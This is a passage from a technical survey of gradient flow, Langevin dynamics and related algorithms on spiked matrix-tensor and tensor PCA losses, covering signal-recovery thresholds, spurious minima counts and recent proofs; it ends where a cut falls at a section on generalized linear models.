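1. Widely separated time scales combine in the simplest way: for three times on different scales, the correlation between the earliest and the latest is the smaller of the two intermediate correlations.
2. Each time scale has its own effective temperature, as if it were in equilibrium.
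3. If several stable solutions exist, the flow chooses the one with the highest energy, because it meets that one first on the way down.

To test the theory, Lang and colleagues integrated the full equations with the DYNAMITE solver for two mixtures. With degrees 3 and 15 and w = 0.8, the theory predicts X = 0.94 at correlations below 0.64 and X = 1.15 above, and the numerical curves moved towards these two steps. With degrees 2 and 9 and w = 0.9, they moved towards the predicted continuous curve and a constant value of 1.05. The extrapolated energies were also consistent with the formula. The curves moved very slowly, especially at low correlations, so the data support the solution but do not confirm its final form.

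One remaining disagreement is whether the flow eventually forgets its past. In the DYNAMITE paper, Lang and colleagues wrote that numerical solutions for mixed losses clearly indicate that it never does so completely. In the later paper, the solutions for random starts all lose their correlation with any fixed earlier time. Very slow forgetting is hard to distinguish from permanent memory in a run of finite length, and much of the evidence for lasting memory comes from equilibrium starts, which the new solution does not cover.

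Rigorous results for mixtures are weaker, because the two bounds on the energy from Sellke's method no longer coincide. Low-temperature Langevin dynamics is guaranteed to reach the highest energy at which marginal minima exist, and it cannot go below E_alg in a fixed time. For the equal mixture of degrees 3 and 4, the final energy therefore lies between −1.700 and −1.644. That range contains the predicted −1.690, but also the energy at which minima are most numerous.

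## When the minima that trap gradient descent become unstable

In a loss made only of noise, gradient flow from a random start approaches marginal minima, whose Hessian spectrum reaches down to zero. A little extra downward curvature turns such a minimum into a saddle. A signal can supply this curvature if its influence does not vanish at the equator. Gradient flow then escapes towards the signal, even if deeper spurious minima are still stable.

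### A matrix and a tensor with the same signal

Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2018), in *Marvels and Pitfalls of the Langevin Algorithm in Noisy High-dimensional Inference*, introduced a model in which this happens, the spiked matrix-tensor model. The signal v lies on the sphere of radius √N, and we observe it twice, through a matrix and through a tensor with p ≥ 3 indices:

Y(i,j) = v_i v_j/√N + noise of variance Δ₂,

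T(i₁,…,i_p) = √((p−1)!) N^(−(p−1)/2) v(i₁) ⋯ v(i_p) + noise of variance Δ_p.

The loss is the negative log-likelihood of a guess x given both observations. It weights each observation by the inverse of its noise variance, so a single polynomial describes both the signal and the noise:

Q(m) = m²/(2Δ₂) + m^p/(pΔ_p).

Up to a constant, the loss is −N Q(m) plus a Gaussian noise function whose covariance at two points with overlap q is N Q(q). The matrix contributes the quadratic term, and the tensor contributes the rough one. As Δ_p grows, the tensor's contribution shrinks and the loss approaches the quadratic loss, which has 2N critical points.

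With the tensor alone, the signal strength that gradient methods need grows with N. In the combined model, all the transitions happen at values of Δ₂ and Δ_p that do not depend on N, so we can compare them directly.

The benchmark is approximate message passing (AMP). This algorithm repeatedly multiplies its current estimate by the data, subtracts a correction for the echo of its previous estimate, and rescales the result. For large N, one number describes its progress. In the version that targets the smallest possible error, the overlap m becomes

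1 − 1/(1 + m/Δ₂ + m^(p−1)/Δ_p)

after one step. When m is small, this is approximately m/Δ₂. A tiny initial overlap therefore grows if 1/Δ₂ exceeds 1, regardless of the noise in the tensor. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues cite a conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm does better in this model.

### Curvature at an uninformative critical point

At a critical point on the equator, the signal term −N Q(m) has zero slope, but it adds −Q″(0) = −1/Δ₂ to the curvature along the direction w towards the signal. This contribution comes entirely from the matrix.

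The noise contributes a random matrix of size √Q″(1), where Q″(1) = 1/Δ₂ + (p−1)/Δ_p. The curvature of the sphere adds its usual common shift, which depends on the energies ε₂ and ε_p of the matrix and tensor parts. The result is

Hessian = √Q″(1) · (W + tI − θwwᵀ),

t = −(2ε₂ + pε_p)/√Q″(1), θ = Q″(0)/√Q″(1),

where W is the random matrix with the semicircle law between −2 and 2. A minimum needs t ≥ 2, and a marginal minimum has t = 2.

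The number θ compares the curvature that the signal creates towards itself with the random curvature of the noise. By the BBP rule, one eigenvalue leaves the semicircle when θ exceeds 1 and settles at t − θ − 1/θ. At a marginal minimum this eigenvalue is

2 − θ − 1/θ = −(θ − 1)²/θ,

which is negative as soon as θ exceeds 1. The marginal minima become saddles at that moment, and each of them has a single downhill direction, which points partly towards the signal.

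Deeper minima typically have a larger t and stay stable up to a larger θ. At t = 2.01, for example, the isolated eigenvalue reaches zero at θ = 1.105.

### The formula for the threshold

If marginal minima are what stops gradient flow, it begins to recover the signal at θ = 1. Squaring Q″(0) = √Q″(1) gives

(1/Δ₂)² = 1/Δ₂ + (p−1)/Δ_p,

and solving for Δ₂ gives the formula that Sarao Mannelli and colleagues derived in 2019:

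Δ₂^GF = (−Δ_p + √(Δ_p² + 4(p−1)Δ_p)) / (2(p−1)).

Gradient flow recovers the signal when Δ₂ is below this value, or equivalently when the signal-to-noise ratio 1/Δ₂ is greater than ½ + ½√(1 + 4(p−1)/Δ_p).

For p = 3, the required ratio rises from 1.37 to 2 to 5 as the tensor noise Δ₃ falls from 4 to 1 to 0.1. A cleaner tensor makes the problem harder for gradient flow, although it contains more information about v. This happens because the loss gives a cleaner tensor more weight, which adds random curvature everywhere but no curvature towards the signal at the equator, where the flow starts.

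### One case in numbers

The table covers the case p = 3, Δ₃ = 1. Q″(0) = 1/Δ₂ and Q″(1) = 1/Δ₂ + 2, so θ = 1 exactly when 1/Δ₂ = 2. The good minimum is the one near the signal, and its overlap m solves (1/Δ₂ + m)²(1 − m²) = 1/Δ₂ + 1.

| 1/Δ₂ | θ | Lowest curvature at marginal minima | Complexity of minima on the equator | Overlap of the good minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.69 |
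| 1.9 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.0011 | 0.77 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.78 |
| 2.3 | 1.11 | −0.022 | 0.0006 | 0.81 |
| 2.7 | 1.25 | −0.105 | no minima | 0.84 |

The complexities come from the average count in *Passed & Spurious*. On the equator and for θ ≤ 1, that count reduces to

½ log(Q″(1)/Q′(1)) − (Q″(1) − Q′(1))/(Q″(1) + Q′(1)).

At 1/Δ₂ = 2 the rate is ½ log(4/3) − 1/7 = 0.00098, compared with 0.0132 for a purely cubic loss. So the matrix has already smoothed the loss considerably when gradient flow starts to succeed. The rate alone gives about 19,000 spurious minima at N = 10,000 and about 10²⁸ at N = 65,535. At these sizes, factors that the rate leaves out can change the counts a great deal.

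Above θ = 1, a critical point with t = 2 is a minimum only if a fluctuation of the noise keeps the Hessian's isolated eigenvalue from being negative. This requirement lowers the complexity by ¾ − θ + θ²/4 + ½ log θ. The reduced complexity reaches zero at 1/Δ₂ = 2.46, so no minima remain on the equator above this ratio.

A few minima survive slightly longer at negative overlap. Reversing the sign of v leaves the matrix part of the data unchanged but reverses the tensor part when p is odd, so the cubic term weakens the downward curvature at negative overlap. In the formula, the last uninformative minima have an overlap of about −0.08 and disappear at a ratio of about 2.57, which is the trivialisation point that *Passed & Spurious* gives.

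The full sequence of thresholds for this case is as follows:

| 1/Δ₂ | What becomes possible or disappears |
|---|---|
| 1 | AMP begins to recover the signal, and below this ratio no estimator can |
| 1.62 | A version of AMP that minimises the loss begins to succeed |
| 2 | Gradient flow begins to succeed |
| 2.19 | Even the deepest typical critical points on the equator have a downhill direction |
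| 2.46 | No minima remain on the equator |
| 2.57 | No uninformative minima remain anywhere |

The value 2.19 comes from comparing the largest t at which critical points have positive complexity with the stability limit θ + 1/θ. At a ratio of 2, the minima on the equator have t between 2 and about 2.005, so a modest increase in θ destabilises all the typical ones. Between 2.19 and 2.46, only minima that a fluctuation keeps stable remain on the equator.

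The version of AMP that succeeds at 1.62 stops only at stationary points of the same loss that gradient flow descends. AMP needs Q″(0) > √Q′(1), while gradient flow needs Q″(0) > √Q″(1). Since Q″(1) exceeds Q′(1) by (p−2)/Δ_p, AMP always succeeds at a lower threshold. Between 1.62 and 2, AMP reaches a good minimum that gradient flow misses, so gradient flow fails there because of the path it takes.

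### Why the remaining minima do no harm

Between ratios of 2 and 2.57, the average number of spurious minima is still exponentially large, and most of them have lower energies than the points where the flow slows down. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues argue that a random start almost never lies in the basins of these minima, and Sellke's theorem supports this for pure polynomial losses.

Once the flow leaves a destabilised minimum, it goes below the threshold energy and could in principle meet a deeper spurious minimum on its way to the signal. The condition θ > 1 shows only that its overlap with the signal starts to grow. The evidence that the flow reaches the signal comes from numerical solutions of the equations of motion, in which the final overlap equals that of the good minimum.

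### The same threshold from the equations of motion

The two-time equations for pure noise extend to this model with one more function, the overlap m(t) with the signal. It obeys

dm/dt = −μ(t) m(t) + Q′(m(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ Q″(C(t,s)) R(t,s) m(s) ds.

The second term is the pull of the signal, and the other two have the same meaning as in pure noise.

Suppose the overlap starts at some tiny value. The rest of the motion is then the same as in pure noise, and the flow reaches its slow, aging stage long before m is large enough to matter. In that stage, three things simplify the equation:

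- μ(t) approaches 2√Q″(1), the value for marginal minima.
- The fast part of the response has total weight 1/√Q″(1), so the integral contributes √Q″(1) · m.
- The slow part of the response has negligible weight over any finite stretch of time, so it drops out.

For small m, Q′(m) is m/Δ₂, and the equation becomes

dm/dt = (1/Δ₂ − √Q″(1)) m.

The overlap grows if 1/Δ₂ exceeds √Q″(1), which is again the condition θ > 1. This derivation does not use a count of critical points, so it is a separate check on the Hessian argument.

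The simplified equation gives the correct threshold but the wrong growth rate above it, because it treats m as constant while the fast response acts. If we let m grow exponentially inside the integral, the growth rate becomes √Q″(1)(θ − 1)²/θ, which equals the magnitude of the negative curvature at the marginal minima. For p = 3 and Δ₃ = 1, the rate is 0.105 at a ratio of 2.7, 0.022 at 2.3 and 0.0007 at 2.05.

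These rates give an estimate of how long the flow stays near the equator. A random start has an overlap of about 1/√N, so the time for the overlap to become large is about log(√N) divided by the rate. At N = 65,535 this is about 50 time units at a ratio of 2.7, 250 at 2.3 and 8,000 at 2.05.

The time gradient flow needs also grows like log N. If we take N to infinity first, the initial overlap is exactly zero and stays zero. The flow therefore recovers the signal in a time independent of N only if the initial overlap, however small, does not shrink with N. Bonnaire and colleagues show that the log N time of the quadratic loss has the same origin.

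### Tests against the solved dynamics

*Passed & Spurious* appeared before the formula, and its estimate of the threshold did not depend on it. It integrates the equations of motion numerically, measures how long the overlap takes to reach half its final value, and fits a power law to find the ratio at which this time diverges. The results, for p = 3, agree with the formula to within 2%:

| Tensor noise Δ₃ | Formula | Extrapolated from the dynamics | No spurious minima above |
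|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 1.35 | 1.57 |

An extrapolated divergence depends on the fitting range, and the numerical solutions must start from a nonzero overlap. For Δ₃ = 4, *Passed & Spurious* varied this initial overlap from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴². The convergence times changed, but all the curves collapsed onto one after rescaling, so the estimated threshold did not depend on the initial overlap.

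Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also tested the mechanism itself. For Δ₃ = 1, they followed the energy over time at four ratios. At 1.5 and 1.9, it settles at the predicted threshold energies, about −1.57 and −1.69. At 2.3 and 2.7, it first levels off near the predicted thresholds, −1.81 and −1.92, and later drops to the energy of the good minimum, about −2.00 and −2.19. At 1.9, they also checked that the lower edge of the Hessian spectrum approaches zero during the descent.

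These curves describe the limit of infinite N. To test them at finite size, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues simulated gradient descent at N = 65,535 on 100 random draws of the data. A full cubic tensor of this size has about 5 × 10¹³ independent entries, so they kept only about N² of them and about N√N entries of the matrix. The simulated energies closely matched the solutions of the equations. At a ratio of 2.3, the complexity on the equator gives about 10¹⁶ spurious minima at this N, if we ignore the factors that the rate leaves out.

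### Slow descent without spurious minima

The speed of gradient flow does not visibly change when the last spurious minima disappear. For Δ₃ = 4, the convergence time in *Passed & Spurious* already rises steeply at ratios well above 1.57, where the loss has no spurious minima, and it follows the same power law on both sides of 1.57.

The growth rate explains why, since from an initial overlap of 10⁻¹⁰ it predicts about 100 time units at a ratio of 2.5 and about 2,000 at 1.57. Even without spurious minima, the flow first descends to nearly flat saddles on the equator and stays near them until its tiny component along the one useful direction has grown. In a benign landscape, the flow is therefore never trapped permanently, but it can still be slow.

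### Sampling with noise

The 2018 study of the model examined Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient flow. If it runs long enough at temperature 1, it samples guesses in proportion to their probability given the data, and the average of these samples has the smallest possible error. Langevin dynamics would therefore eventually match or beat AMP, but this may take time exponential in N.

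The escape argument also applies here, except that the noise spreads x over a region instead of letting it settle at a point. Let q be the overlap between two positions that the dynamics visits while stuck in the same region. The condition for escape becomes Q″(0) > √Q″(q). Since q is less than 1, the tensor contributes less random curvature, and the threshold is lower than for gradient flow. For p = 3, the formula in Sarao Mannelli and colleagues' 2018 study gives a required ratio equal to the larger of √(2/Δ₃) and 1. At Δ₃ = 1, this ratio is 1.41 (with q = 0.29), compared with 2 for gradient flow and 1 for AMP.

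In their numerical solutions, started from an overlap of 10⁻⁴⁰, the escape time diverged at a ratio of about 1.39. The threshold was much harder to extrapolate for p = 4, where the escape times are longer and the numerical method becomes unstable at large times. An older criterion, based on whether glassy states exist at equilibrium, gave the right qualitative picture but did not match the numerical threshold.

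With Δ₂ fixed at 0.7, lowering the tensor noise Δ₃ lets AMP reach a higher overlap within a few dozen steps. Langevin dynamics would eventually reach the same overlap, but the time it needs increases sharply as Δ₃ falls, and the formula predicts that this time diverges at Δ₃ = 0.98.

A simple remedy in this model is to run the dynamics on the matrix part alone and then gradually switch on the tensor. The matrix gives x some overlap with the signal, and the tensor then increases this overlap instead of trapping x at the equator. The procedure deliberately uses the wrong weights for the data, although the correct ones are known. Earlier work has shown that using the wrong weights never helps AMP. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues leave open why AMP avoids the difficulty. They also point out that the remedy requires knowing which part of the loss is easy to optimise, which we rarely know in other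 problems.

### Proved results and assumptions

Some parts of this account are better established than others. *Passed & Spurious* proves the formula for the average number of minima at each overlap and energy, building on the theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues for the spiked tensor model. Markov's inequality then implies that typical losses also have no uninformative minima above 2.57. The equations that track AMP have also been proved for a general class of models.

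The average number of spurious minima does not prove that a typical loss has exponentially many of them at a ratio of 2 or 2.3. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues studied typical losses with the replica method, which is not rigorous, and found numerically that the typical and average complexities coincide as the overlap goes to zero. At nonzero overlap the average may exceed the typical number, so a typical loss could lose its last spurious minima at a ratio somewhat below 2.57.

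The threshold for gradient flow was a conjecture when it was published in 2019. Mathematicians had rigorously derived the two-time equations for closely related models without a signal, but the analysis of how the equations' solutions behave at long times relied on physicists' aging theory.

The Hessian argument also assumes that typical marginal minima are the ones that trap the flow. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues call this a working hypothesis. They justify it by noting that these minima are the most numerous and the flattest, which makes them natural candidates for having the largest basins. But the mixed losses without a signal show that the number of minima does not reliably predict where descent ends.

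In this model, however, the condition θ = 1 does not involve the energy, so the threshold is the same for every marginal minimum on the equator. As long as the overlap is negligible, the path of the flow depends only on the noise, which is independent of v. The signal is therefore a random direction relative to the Hessian at the point where the flow slows down. If the spectrum there is a semicircle that touches zero, the BBP rule applies even if the point is not typical.

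This reasoning fails if the data make the random part of the Hessian depend on the signal, as in phase retrieval. The same mechanism operates there, but the threshold depends on which marginal minima the flow approaches.

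## Why gradient descent fails on tensor PCA

In the spiked matrix-tensor model, gradient flow can escape the equator because the matrix creates downward curvature there. Tensor PCA has only the tensor, with k ≥ 3 indices, and its signal has no curvature on the equator, so no fixed signal strength lets gradient flow escape. But a random start lies slightly off the equator, with an overlap of about 1/√N with the signal, and a signal strength that grows with N can produce enough curvature there for gradient flow to escape.

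### The strength a random start needs

Ben Arous and colleagues found a band of uninformative minima around the equator. Its width is of order λ^(−1/(k−2)), so a random start lies outside it only if λ exceeds a multiple of N^((k−2)/2). For k = 3 and large λ, their formulas give m = 0.426/λ as the edge of the band, where m is the overlap with the signal. At N = 10,000 a typical start has m = 0.01, so it lies outside the band once λ exceeds about 43.

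Ben Arous and colleagues infer from this band that descent fails. They call this inference heuristic, but the scaling agrees with what Richard and Montanari had predicted for AMP and for power iteration, which repeatedly applies the tensor to the current guess. AMP is therefore not the right benchmark here, although it is in the matrix-tensor model.

Some methods, such as tensor unfolding, work better than gradient descent. Unfolding rearranges the data into a matrix. For k = 4 the matrix is N² × N², and the signal becomes a rank-one term of strength λ. The noise entries have size about 1/√N, so the largest singular value of the noise is of order √(N²)/√N = √N. By the BBP rule, the signal is distinguishable from the noise once λ exceeds a multiple of √N. The same calculation gives a threshold of order N^((k−2)/4) for every even k.

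For odd k, Hopkins, Shi and Steurer reached this scaling with the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly large convex relaxations. *Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA* (Das and Schramm, 2026) reviews these results and the evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm does better. The evidence consists of reductions from other problems that researchers believe are hard and lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithms, so the claim remains a conjecture.

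For k = 3 and N = 10,000, N^((k−2)/4) is 10 and N^((k−2)/2) is 100. For k = 4, they are 100 and 10,000. With unlimited computing time, λ = 0.853 is enough for k = 3 at any large N.

These powers of N leave out constants, and the threshold for efficient algorithms has no sharp constant. *Smooth Trade-off for Tensor PCA via Sharp Bounds for Kikuchi Matrices* (2025) studies algorithms that can succeed with a weaker signal by running longer. Roughly, an algorithm that runs in time N^O(D) succeeds at λ of order (N/D)^((k−2)/4). For k = 3, succeeding at half the signal strength requires D to be 16 times as large.

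### A theorem about curvature

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (*Algorithmic thresholds for tensor PCA*, 2018) proved that gradient flow succeeds above the larger threshold. If λ = N^a with a > (k−2)/2, and the starting point is drawn uniformly from the hemisphere facing the signal, the overlap comes within any chosen distance of 1 in time independent of N. The theorem also covers Langevin dynamics at any fixed temperature.

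Their explanation does not involve minima. Suppose we remove the noise from the loss and run Langevin dynamics on the signal term alone, at inverse temperature β. For small m, the overlap follows approximately

dm/dt = βλk m^(k−1) − m.

The first term is the pull of the signal. The second comes from the random motion, which carries x back towards the equator because nearly all of the sphere lies there. The overlap grows only if βλk m^(k−2) exceeds 1. At m = 1/√N and fixed β, this again requires λ of order N^((k−2)/2).

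The proof with the noise included shows that the noise does not push x unusually hard toward or away from the signal v during the short escape. The random starting point is independent of v, so under the noise alone the overlap of x with v stays of order 1/√N.

They also let the signal exponent k be any real number of at least 1 while keeping the noise the same. For k below 2, a large enough constant λ gives a nonzero overlap from a random start, while for k above 2, λ has to grow with N. The pure noise loss has the same minima in both cases, but the second derivative of Nm^k at overlap 1/√N diverges with N for k below 2 and vanishes for k above 2.

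The proof of failure is less complete. For λ = N^a with a < (k−2)/2, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved that Langevin dynamics at any fixed temperature takes at least exp(cN^ε) time, for some small ε, to leave the neighbourhood of the equator. But their theorem assumes a starting point drawn from thermal equilibrium in the noise loss, so the start depends on the noise. They conjectured the same for a uniformly random start, and Das and Schramm still list it as open.

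### Failure without any minima

A loss without spurious minima can still be hard for samplers such as Langevin dynamics. Bandeira, Maillard and colleagues (2022) give an example in *On free energy barriers in Gaussian priors*. They take k = 3, remove the noise and sample points with weight exp(1.05 N m³). The weight keeps increasing from the equator to the signal, so there is no local optimum between them.

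The total weight at overlap m also depends on how much of the sphere lies there, a share of about (1 − m²)^(N/2). Relative to the equator, the total weight is

exp(N · [1.05m³ + ½ log(1 − m²)]).

The bracket is zero at m = 0, falls to −0.020 at m = 0.37 and rises to 0.030 at m = 0.76. At N = 1,000, the region near the signal has about 10¹³ times the weight of the equator, while the region between them has about 10⁻⁹ times the weight of the equator. A sampler that takes small steps has to pass through this bottleneck, which takes time of order exp(0.020N). Physicists call the bottleneck a free-energy barrier, because free energy combines the loss with the volume available at each m.

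Gradient flow on the same noiseless loss has no random motion to carry it back, so its overlap m follows dm/dt = kλm^(k−1)(1 − m²) and always grows from a positive start. This takes a time of about N^((k−2)/2)/(k(k−2)λ), which is only about 3 units for k = 3, N = 10,000 and λ = 10. Weak curvature alone therefore slows gradient flow but does not trap it.

Gradient flow gets trapped below the threshold only if the loss contains noise. While the overlap m is tiny, the noise leads x towards marginal minima, as it would in a loss without a signal. By the previous section's criterion, the signal destabilises such a minimum if θ, the signal's curvature divided by the noise's, exceeds 1. For k = 3 and small m, θ = 3.46λm. At m = 0.01, θ reaches 1 at λ = 29. At λ = 10, θ is only 0.35, so the minima near the starting overlap remain stable.

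The temperature therefore determines which obstacle matters. Random motion keeps the sampler from finding the signal if βλ is small compared with N^((k−2)/2). If the sampler uses the correct posterior distribution, then β = λ up to a constant, and this obstacle disappears once λ exceeds order N^((k−2)/4). For λ between that order and N^((k−2)/2), only the roughness of the noise could stop the sampler. Bandeira and colleagues describe how posterior samplers behave in this range as an open problem.

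The two explanations give the same exponent because both depend on comparing the signal's curvature, λm^(k−2), with an opposing effect that doesn't grow with N. Removing the minima would help gradient flow but not dynamics at fixed temperature. Even for gradient flow, the minima survive only because the signal has so little curvature near the equator.

The noise can also help recovery from a few starting points. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath note that for large constant λ there are points with overlap of order 1/√N from which Langevin dynamics does recover the signal, because the slope of the noise there happens to point strongly towards v. With the signal alone there are no such points. Finding them would require knowing v, and a random start almost never hits one.

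### The information exponent

Online stochastic gradient descent uses each data sample for one step and then discards it, so it never descends a fixed rough loss and has no fixed set of spurious minima to get stuck in. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) studies problems in which the population loss, the average loss over all possible data, depends only on the overlap m and decreases steadily from m = 0 to m = 1.

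They define the information exponent k as the degree of the first non-constant term in the expansion of the population loss around m = 0. The number of samples n that online descent needs from a random start depends on it as follows:

| Information exponent | Samples needed, up to logarithmic factors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | linear regression |
| 2 | N | phase retrieval, spiked matrix |
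| k ≥ 3 | N^(k−1) | spiked tensor of degree k |

To see where N^(k−1) comes from, let δ be the step size. Each step increases the overlap by about (δ/N)m^(k−1), so escaping from an initial overlap of 1/√N takes about N^(k/2)/δ steps. Over n steps, the random errors of the gradients add up to about δ√n/N. This total must stay below the initial overlap, so δ can be at most √(N/n). Substituting the largest allowed δ into n = N^(k/2)/δ gives n = N^(k−1).

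If each sample is a tensor whose signal and noise entries have fixed strength, averaging n of them has the same effect as raising λ to about √(n/N). The threshold of N^(k−1) samples then corresponds to λ of order N^((k−2)/2), the same scaling as for gradient flow. Here it is a theorem that, with fewer samples, a random start and δ at most of order √(N/n), the largest overlap along the whole path tends to zero.

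This initial search uses almost all the data. Once the overlap reaches a fixed positive value, about N more samples bring it close to 1, whatever the exponent.

A small change in the problem can change the exponent. Suppose we fit samples y = f(a·v), with Gaussian a, using the same function f. The exponent k is then the degree of the first non-constant term in f's expansion in Hermite polynomials, the orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian data. The function x³ has exponent 1 because its expansion has a linear term, while x³ − 3x is the third Hermite polynomial and has exponent 3. For x³ − 3x at N = 3,000, N^(k−1) is 9 million, and the simulations in the 2020 paper used 90 million samples.

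According to *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025), switching from online descent to two gradient steps on the same batch can replace the information exponent with the smaller generative exponent, the lowest exponent that any transformation of the outputs y can produce. For example, cubing the outputs of x³ − 3x gives them a linear part and lowers the exponent to 1. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) identifies the learning rate as another factor and notes that the best known guarantees for full-batch gradient flow still depend on the information exponent.

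### Averaging the gradient

Averaging over many points also partly cancels the noise in a single tensor. The noise losses at two random points have correlation q^k, where the overlap q between the points is about 1/√N, so they are nearly independent. For odd k, the signal's gradient is proportional to m^(k−1) and points towards v everywhere, so averaging preserves it.

Biroli, Cammarota and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019), in *How to iron out rough landscapes and get optimal performances*, used this idea in averaged gradient descent:

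1. Place a centre at the origin, inside the sphere.
2. Draw R random points on the sphere around the centre and average their gradients.
3. Move the centre against the average gradient and repeat.
4. When the centre reaches the sphere, the R points coincide, and ordinary gradient descent takes over.

The method changes the gradient in the first phase, and through it the start of the second phase. The loss and its minima stay as they were. In a simplified version, the centre follows the first average gradient straight to the sphere and arrives at an overlap of order λN^(−(k−1)/4). It lies outside the band of minima if λm^(k−2) exceeds a constant. Inserting the overlap gives

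λ^(k−1) > C N^((k−1)(k−2)/4), or λ > C′ N^((k−2)/4).

For even k, the average gradient vanishes because the gradients on one side of the equator cancel those on the other. The method then uses the average Hessian, which contains the signal as a rank-one term. When λ is above order N^((k−2)/4), the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue has a nonzero overlap with v.

For k = 3, the threshold falls like √N/R^(1/4) as the number of points R grows, until R is of order N. Adding more points does not lower it further, so a moderate number is enough.

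Biroli and colleagues do not prove that the full method works. They simulated k = 3 with N up to 2,000 and infinitely many points, and found a threshold of about 0.37N^(1/4). Extrapolated to N = 10,000, this threshold is 3.7, compared with 43 for clearing the band from a random start.

In these runs, the second phase succeeded when λm exceeded about 0.33 at the start of that phase. This threshold lies between 0.29, where the criterion θ = 1 is met and marginal minima become unstable, and 0.426, where the band of minima ends. Descent therefore succeeded from inside the band, and Biroli and colleagues suggest two reasons. The average count may overstate the number of minima, and descent may succeed while some minima remain.

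### Replacing the vector with a matrix

Ding, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Tensor PCA via Normalized Stochastic Gradient Ascent with Overparameterization*, instead replace the unknown vector with an N × N matrix. They start from the identity matrix and take normalised gradient steps, each on a fresh sample, then use the matrix's leading eigenvector as the estimate.

Starting from the identity matrix gives the method an advantage. Scaled to unit length, the identity has overlap 1/√N with the rank-one matrix formed from the signal, whereas the rank-one matrix formed from a random vector has an overlap of only about 1/N. At N = 10,000, these overlaps are 0.01 and about 0.0001.

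The proof covers k ≥ 4. With samples of fixed signal strength, the method recovers v with constant probability from about N^⌈k/2⌉ samples, up to logarithmic factors (⌈k/2⌉ is k/2 rounded up). For k = 4 this is N², compared with N³ for online descent on a vector, or 10,000 samples instead of a million at N = 100.

For even k, the method matches the best known efficient methods. For odd k, it needs √N times as many samples, but Ding and colleagues remove this gap by giving it information computed beforehand from the whole tensor. Without this information, the method needs N³ samples for k = 5, compared with N^2.5 for the best known methods and N⁴ for online descent.

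### Local search for sparse signals

If most entries of the signal are zero, the number s of nonzero entries also affects the threshold. Lovig, Sheehan and colleagues (2025) study exact recovery of signals with entries 0 and 1, or −1, 0 and 1, in *Almost-Optimal Local-Search Methods for Sparse Tensor PCA*.

Earlier work by Chen, Sheehan and Zadik showed that a natural class of low-temperature Markov chains does badly here. These chains move between vectors with exactly s ones by swapping one position at a time. For k = 3, N = 10,000, s = 100 and noise of variance 1 in each entry, exact recovery is possible from λ = 10, the best efficient methods need λ = 1,000, and the chains need λ = 100,000, all up to logarithmic factors.

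Lovig and colleagues close the gap between the chains and the best efficient methods by changing the search. They allow any number of nonzero entries but add a penalty that grows with this number, and they choose the start according to the sparsity:

- For s up to order √N, the search starts from a vector with two nonzero entries, both correct. Trying all pairs takes about N² attempts.
- For larger s and entries 0 and 1, it starts from the vector of all ones.
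- For larger s, entries of both signs and odd k, it starts from a vector computed from the tensor, with overlap at least N^(−1/4). The search accepts a change only if the objective improves by more than a random amount.

The random amounts make the decisions at successive steps independent, so the path is simple enough to analyse. In all three cases, Lovig and colleagues prove exact recovery in polynomial time at the best known efficient threshold, up to logarithmic factors. They leave out large s with both signs and even k because they know of no equally simple start there, though their analysis shows that any start with an overlap of N^(−1/4) would be enough.

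### Averaging a hot run

All of these methods depart from running a plain Markov chain from a random start. In October 2026, Das and Schramm proved that a chain can reach the efficient threshold if we also use the average of its path. Part I of their work treats signals with entries ±1 and a chain that changes one entry at a time, and Part II by Das and Schramm treats Langevin dynamics on the sphere. For odd k, the algorithm has three steps:

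1. Run the dynamics from a random start at a very high temperature.
2. Average all the positions it visits and rescale the average to the sphere.
3. Start a second run from this point, at a constant low temperature.

At high temperature the dynamics wanders almost uniformly over the sphere, and its position at any one time contains almost no information about v. But the loss biases it slightly, and its average position is approximately proportional to the average downhill gradient over the whole sphere. Biroli and colleagues obtained the same vector by sampling many points at once. At the efficient threshold, this vector has an overlap with v of order N^(−1/4), about 0.1 at N = 10,000, which is enough for the second run to escape.

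For even k, the average position is uninformative, so the second run starts from the leading eigenvector of a matrix that measures how the coordinates vary together during the hot run.

Das and Schramm prove that the final overlap tends to 1, with probability approaching 1 as N grows, whenever λ exceeds a sufficiently large constant times N^((k−2)/4). The second run starts from a point computed with the same noise that appears in the loss it descends, so in principle that point could lie next to a spurious minimum. The proof has to account for this dependence.

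If the starting overlap is well above λ^(−1/(k−1)), the signal outweighs even the worst possible noise. Near the efficient threshold the starting overlap is smaller, so Das and Schramm need a separate argument for values of λ up to about N^(1/(4k)) times the threshold, a factor of 2.2 for k = 3 and N = 10,000.

The guaranteed running time is long. On the sphere, the high-temperature run lasts about N^(2k−2) time units for odd k, which is about 10¹⁶ when k = 3 and N = 10,000. For signals with entries ±1, the whole procedure takes about N^(3k) operations, while spectral methods take about N^k. Das and Schramm attribute the difference to their analysis, which requires an extremely high temperature, and expect the true running time to be shorter.

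The method leaves the loss and all its spurious minima unchanged, but it changes the temperature and outputs an average instead of a final position. It is not known whether the averaging is necessary. Das and Schramm believe it is for λ far below N^((k−2)/2), because lowering the temperature without averaging would start the low-temperature run from a point that carries almost no information about v. A proof that averaging is necessary would also settle the conjecture that Langevin dynamics fails from a random start, but existing free-energy barrier arguments seem too weak to provide one.

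## Counts, energies and thresholds in losses built from data

So far the rough part of the loss has been a polynomial with Gaussian coefficients. A training loss is an average over examples, each of which passes through a non-linear function, so it is not Gaussian. The Kac–Rice formula still applies, but its factors are harder to evaluate because the gradient at a point is no longer Gaussian and depends on the loss and the Hessian there. Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli (2019) found a way around this difficulty in *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*.

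### Counting through the labels

Suppose that each of the n examples has a data vector a_i with N independent standard Gaussian entries. It is simplest here to give x and v length 1, so that m = x·v. The predicted label of an example is ŷ_i = a_i·x, the true label is y_i = a_i·v, and the loss is

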